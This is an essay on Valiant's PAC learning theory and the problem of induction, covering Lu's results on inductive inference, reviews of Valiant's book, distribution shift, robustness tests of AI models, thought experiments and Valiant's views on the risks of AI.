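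Suppose that either all emeralds are green, or they are all grue for some date or other. Someone who predicts green until a blue emerald turns up, and blue from then on, will make at most one mistake. Someone who always expects the change to come with the next emerald will be wrong every time if all emeralds are green. This argument for predicting green assumes that the colour changes at most once, but not that green is a more natural or simpler property than grue. If the colour could switch back and forth in any pattern, every method of prediction would be wrong every time on some sequence of emeralds.

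Lu (2023), in *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?*, works out exactly how much one must assume for a guarantee of this kind. The true rule belongs to a known class and never changes. Cases can arrive in any order, even one chosen by an opponent to make the learner fail. The learner labels each case and then sees the correct label. Lu asks when a learner can be sure of keeping its errors within a finite limit, which may depend on the true rule but not on the cases.

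The answer is that the class must be divisible into a numbered, possibly infinite list of smaller classes, each with a learner that never makes more than some fixed number of errors on it. Lu's method runs all these learners at once. At each step it follows the learner with the lowest total of errors so far plus place on the list.

Suppose the true rule is in the third class, whose learner makes at most two errors. That learner's score never exceeds five, so the method never follows a learner with a higher score. It can therefore follow at most five learners, and it drops each of them after at most five errors. This limits it to 25 errors in total, however long it runs.

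Lu assumes a fixed truth instead of a fixed distribution. The savannah can turn into a rain forest, as long as the same rule determines which plants are edible in both. The learner must also find out the right answer after every prediction, which could harm an animal that has to eat a plant to learn whether it is poisonous. Lu also puts no limit on computation, whereas Valiant insists that learning must be feasible.

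The guarantee is also weaker than it looks, because the learner can never be certain that it has made its last mistake. The limit of 25 depends on where the true rule is on the list, which the learner doesn't know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes William James's remark that "no bell tolls" when science has found the right answer.

Lu also covers the case in which the true rule isn't in the class, or in which there is no true rule. The learner can no longer expect to stop making errors, but it can keep its expected number of errors close to that of any given rule in the class. The gap grows roughly as the square root of the number of cases, so the gap per case shrinks towards zero. As with Harman and Kulkarni's theorem, this guarantee is useful only if some rule in the class predicts well.

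### How readers received the book

Reviews of *Probably Approximately Correct* by academic philosophers are hard to find. Philosophers who write about this mathematics have mostly discussed Harman and Kulkarni. An entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends Valiant's fifth chapter as "an accessible account" of PAC learning and its relationship to the problem of induction, but the rest of the entry is about a different tradition of learning theory.

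The closest thing to a philosophical review is the chemist Schrier's 2020 piece on the book in the magazine Philosophy Now. He notes that Valiant mentions epistemology only in passing. In his view, PAC learning provides "an interesting twist on Hume's critique", which Valiant doesn't pursue. The twist is that a learner with no theory of its subject can still work out how uncertain its predictions are. This is true only if the invariance assumption holds. If the world has changed, the learner's estimate of its own accuracy will be wrong along with its predictions.

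Peter McCluskey was less impressed in his *Book review* on the blog Bayesian Investor (2016). He grants that Valiant gives learnability a rigorous meaning and adds, "I suppose that's important for something, but I can't recall what." He says little about induction and complains mostly about the writing and the later chapters on artificial intelligence.

In his SIAM News review, Davis calls PAC learning elegant but denies that it is a universal framework for learning. He thinks it naturally fits only the learning of categories from labelled examples, where the category has an exact or nearly exact definition. Davis quotes Valiant's passing remark that "we may have figured out that each animal belongs to one species". People presumably learned this too, but they first had to notice that animals fall into groups at all, which is different from sorting labelled animals into a category.

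Davis also complains that the book leaves out most of the alternatives. Valiant mentions the theory of Vapnik and Chervonenkis only in an endnote and doesn't mention Bayesian learning. Omitting Bayesian learning is strange in a book that discusses the problem of induction, since many philosophers regard Bayesian reasoning as the right way to learn from experience. A Bayesian gives each hypothesis an initial probability, called a prior, and revises it as evidence comes in.

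Aaronson points out that a PAC learner has to decide only which hypotheses to consider, while a Bayesian must also decide how probable each one is. In return, the Bayesian doesn't have to assume anything about the distribution of the cases, as the PAC learner does. Still, a chapter on the Bayesian approach wouldn't have given Valiant an answer to Hume. Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that a Bayesian who sincerely believes the prior must also believe that the resulting predictions are the best available, but a sceptic would ask what justifies the prior.

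## When to trust what a system has learned

People have to decide which experts to trust even though Hume's problem of induction remains unanswered. Valiant points out that they rely every day on experts who work outside any strict science. A doctor or a car mechanic draws on experience, including that of teachers, and clients can judge this expertise by how often the diagnoses turn out to be right. Pundits make predictions about politics and the economy, but hardly anybody checks them later. Valiant thinks these predictions often seem little better than random guesses.

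Valiant's account suggests that in subjects without a theory, we should trust a person or a system only as far as someone has checked their results on cases representative of those still to come.

The number of checks needed depends on the error rate one wants to rule out. If a mechanic gets at least 1% of diagnoses wrong, the chance of 300 independent correct diagnoses in a row is at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 checked diagnoses without an error give 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, however the mechanic reaches them. The PAC bound needed a small class of rules because the learner chose its rule to fit the same examples that served as evidence for it. Checking fresh cases avoids that problem, but it still requires the invariance assumption that future cars will be like the ones checked.

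A pundit who forecasts financial crises can't build such a record, because crises are too rare. Finding one who predicted the last crisis doesn't help much. If 1,000 pundits each answered ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, on average about one would get all ten right.

A bad record is also hard to interpret. Valiant gives three possible explanations for the failure to predict the 2008 crisis: the forecasters used the wrong algorithm or data, the past held no reliable information, or it held reliable information that no one could feasibly extract. A rival with a long record of success would show that the first explanation was right, but if everyone fails, all three remain possible.

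Valiant told Carroll that a learned system's predictions may be good on average over many cases, but that the promise for any single case is "very weak", so people should be very careful with AI in safety-critical uses. A 1% error rate could mean that a doctor makes mistakes at random, or that the doctor misdiagnoses the same rare kind of patient every time.

### When the mix of cases changes

In Davis's example in SIAM News, the learner concludes that mammals bear live young. If egg-layers make up 1% of the mammals it meets while learning, and it recognises all the others, the rule's error on mammals is 1%. If somebody then uses the same rule in a place where egg-layers make up 40% of the mammals, its error on mammals rises to 40%, solely because the mix of mammals is different.

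Davis also imagines a sample in which 99.9% of the mammals are platypuses and echidnas. The learner would probably conclude that mammals must lay eggs, and by the PAC definition that conclusion would be approximately correct for that mix of animals. Almost anywhere else, it would be wrong about nearly every mammal.

The damage is limited if the new cases are of familiar kinds. If no kind of case becomes more than k times as common, the error can't become more than k times as large. Egg-layers became 40 times as common among the mammals and the error grew 40-fold, the most this limit allows. There is no such limit for kinds of cases that never occurred during learning. Shafer was right that many methods can still work when the mix of cases changes, if the relation between features and labels stays the same. In this example the relation stayed the same, but the rule failed because all its mistakes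 were in a group that used to be rare.

An error rate therefore means little unless one knows which cases it covers. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes this point about automated driving. Developers test a car in particular places, weather and traffic, and need further evidence before they can claim it drives well in other conditions.

That evidence can be hard to get because the right answers often arrive late or never. A company that predicts which customers will leave has to wait to see who does. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, explain that practitioners therefore often watch for changes in the incoming data, but such a change doesn't show what is happening to the system's accuracy. If cats became more common among Davis's mammals and dogs less common, the data would change but the rule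 would work as well as before.

Leest and colleagues propose reproducing the change on data for which the tester already has the right answers. The tester must first find out what caused the change, because a real change in the population and a fault in the software that prepares the data can look the same. In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved estimates of how well the system was working and how much a repair would help. This seems unlikely to work for an entirely new kind of fraud, since there would be no old examples to reproduce it from.

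The loss of accuracy can be large. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) compares how well an AI model distinguished tumours from normal tissue at one site with how well it did on 20 batches of 5,000 samples from another. The measure was the AUC, which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen tumour a higher score than a randomly chosen normal sample. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The AUC fell by about 0.25 in all 20 batches. A different proportion of tumours can't explain the drop, because it doesn't affect the AUC. The agreement between the batches rules out an unlucky sample, but they all came from the same site, so they are weak evidence about how the model would do at others.

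### Small changes to easy questions

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested AI models on much smaller changes. They wrote short tasks that most people can do, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture, and kept a task only if at least three of four human raters solved it. They also wrote three variants of each of the 136 remaining tasks, changing details such as names or layout but requiring the same skill. They put each of the resulting 544 questions to 18 models six times.

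The five best models gave the right answer on 96% to 98% of single tries. Kelly and colleagues then used the six tries to estimate how often a model would get all sixteen answers right if it tried each of a task's four versions four times. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure, and the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

Some of this drop comes from multiplying probabilities. A model that was right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get all sixteen answers right only 61% of the time. The real models did better because when a model gets a question wrong, it often gets it wrong again. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on every try.

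The errors cluster much less across the variants of a task. Among the best 12 models, failing one version only weakly predicted failing another, and a model that made an error on a task usually did so on just one of the four versions. This is more worrying than the averages, because someone who has checked a system on one case will naturally expect it to manage the next case that looks the same to a person. In one set of four spatial questions, for example, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while there were few errors on the other three. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model had missed the detail that mattered and either solved a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise.

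These scores don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. Individual human raters solved about 91% of the original versions, and on the larger pool of candidate questions they tended to do worst in the categories where models did best. An examiner who watches a person solve a hard logic puzzle can safely assume that the person can also count mugs, but can't safely assume the same of an AI model.

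### Judging imaginary cases

If human judgement also comes from examples, it should be unreliable on unusual cases too. According to Schrier, Valiant criticises philosophical thought experiments for this reason. They typically require a judgement about a strange situation, and learning works only if past examples represent the case in question. Schrier illustrates this with the puzzle of how many grains of sand make a heap. People have seen many heaps and many things that are clearly not heaps, but very few cases in between.

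The heap is an awkward example because it may have no right answer. The criticism fits the trolley problem better. That problem asks whether it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and hardly anybody has experience of such choices. Habaraduwa (2024), in *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations*, remarks that driving tests don't include the trolley problem. Examiners check practical skills and have some faith that the driver will otherwise do the right thing.

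Other thought experiments don't depend on a learned feeling for cases. The Philosophers' Magazine describes how Galileo attacked the theory that heavy things fall faster than light ones. Suppose a light object is tied to a heavy one and both are dropped. According to the theory, the light object should slow the heavy one down, but the pair should also fall faster than the heavy one alone, because together they weigh more. We can see that these predictions conflict without any experience of how tied objects fall.

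The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* raises the question of why philosophers should be more wary of the method than scientists are. Valiant's account suggests an answer for cases like the trolley problem. Physicists can often test what a thought experiment predicts, as Galileo's readers could by dropping objects. An immediate judgment about the trolley problem can't be checked against a later result, so it is closer to a pundit's forecast than to a mechanic's diagnosis.

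### Whether a good record is enough

Habaraduwa thinks that a record of good predictions isn't enough reason to trust a model. In his view, a model produced by induction is another phenomenon that needs explaining, not an explanation of the first one. Such models can generalise to cases like those they learned from, while a good explanation also covers cases unlike any that people have seen. Astronomers can predict that the Sun will die, although nobody has watched it happen, and general relativity predicted black holes before anyone had observed one.

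*Deep Learning and Knowledge* (2024) supports this view with a better example, taken from Leibniz. All the peoples known to the ancient Greeks and Romans had observed that day turns to night within twenty-four hours. Visitors to Nova Zembla, in the Arctic, later found that this isn't always true. More data from the ancient world wouldn't have helped, because practically nobody lived where the rule fails. An astronomical theory explains why the rule holds in Rome and where it fails.

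This objection is serious because a checked record can't provide that warning, but an explanation needs checking too. Valiant recounts the argument that after any great event, people produce explanations so plausible that they think somebody could have spotted the causes beforehand. Newton's theory deserved more trust than those explanations because people had tested it on planets, tides, pendulums and projectiles. Its advantage over a bare record is that all this evidence also supports its predictions about the Arctic.

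Where no such theory exists, people can do without an explanation, as they do with one another. *Deep Learning and Knowledge* draws on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who observed that witty people can't say how they make good jokes. We find out whether someone speaks Italian by talking to them in Italian, not by asking for the rules of grammar. By the same standard, the paper accepts neural networks for skills such as recognising images, but it adds that their mistakes can be very unlike human ones. Changing a few pixels in a photograph of an elephant, too slightly for anyone to notice, has led a network to classify it as a car. People trust human experts partly because they know roughly how those experts go wrong, and they have much less experience of how networks go wrong.

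The reply from human skill is weakest where the past decisions are themselves in question. A company could train a network on its old job applications and the names of those it hired, then test it on more of the same records. A network that had learned the selectors' prejudices would pass, because the test would compare its choices with theirs and not with who would have done the job well. *Deep Learning and Knowledge* also points out that rejected candidates sometimes sue, and that the selectors must then give reasons, as a judge must for a verdict. People may be owed reasons even when the decision was right, and a record of accuracy cannot supply them.

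### Explosives and drugs

In 2016 an interviewer from Quanta Magazine asked Valiant whether people should be as vigilant about where they deploy AI systems as about how they program them. Valiant conceded that a system that learns from its environment may, in some environments, behave in harmful ways that nobody could foresee. But he wasn't very worried in general. He expected people to understand machine intelligence "in the same way we understand the physics of explosives", which is well enough to prevent most unintended damage.

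The comparison doesn't fit the concession. Someone who knows the composition of an explosive charge can calculate roughly what it will do, but knowing a learning algorithm isn't enough to predict what it will learn, because that also depends on the examples. Valiant himself writes in his book that the success of such algorithms is foreseeable but that their course varies with the environment. The crossing-out method for learning "and" rules takes a few sentences to describe, and one can prove how many examples it needs. But the method alone doesn't determine whether the result will be that mammals bear live young or that they lay eggs.

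A person can at least read a rule as short as that. *Deep Learning and Knowledge* describes the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012. Each artificial neuron does arithmetic that a high school student could follow, but there are 650,000 of them, with 60 million adjustable numbers, and nobody can understand what they compute together.

The training data sometimes give a clue about whether to trust a system. Deep Patient, a network that predicts illnesses from medical records, had surprising trouble with uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected this was because doctors often screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test reveals little about the patient. The philosopher Emily Sullivan takes this as a sign that the network was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests. If she is right, its performance at one hospital would be a poor guide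 to its performance at another where doctors order tests differently, and even a perfect understanding of the training algorithm would not be enough to reveal this.

Valiant was more guarded a year after the explosives remark, when Kearns interviewed him for *A. M. Turing Award Oral History Interview with Leslie Gabriel Valiant* (2017). He said that PAC learning defines what a learner should achieve but leaves open how to achieve it. He compared recent progress in machine learning to other areas of computing where people use shortcuts that work but don't understand when or why.

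Valiant's view of the largest risks hasn't changed. *The Importance of Being Educable* (2024) has a section titled "No Technological Singularity". He told Carroll that the fear of machines becoming superintelligent in some way nobody understands, and then taking over, is misplaced, because machines will learn and reason by processes that people do understand. This argument has the same weakness as the explosives remark, because people can understand how a machine learns without knowing what it has learned.

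In the same interview, though, he compared AI to chemistry and to new drugs. Drug companies test their products thoroughly, although nobody can predict whether a drug will succeed or be sure that the tests are foolproof. This comparison fits his theory much better. Researchers often can't deduce from chemistry whether a drug will help, so they try it on a sample of patients and count the results. But the drug comparison justifies less confidence than the one with explosives, because it covers only tested systems used in conditions like those of the test.

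The comparison with drug trials may also fit future systems less well than present ones. According to The New Yorker's *What Does It Really Mean to Learn?*, Valiant argues that current AI systems are not yet "educable", partly because they don't get much smarter after their expensive training ends. He told Carroll that educable machines would bring "great dangers", since the results would depend on what people chose to teach them. Unlike a drug, a machine that keeps learning may change after its trial, so its testers would have to keep checking it.
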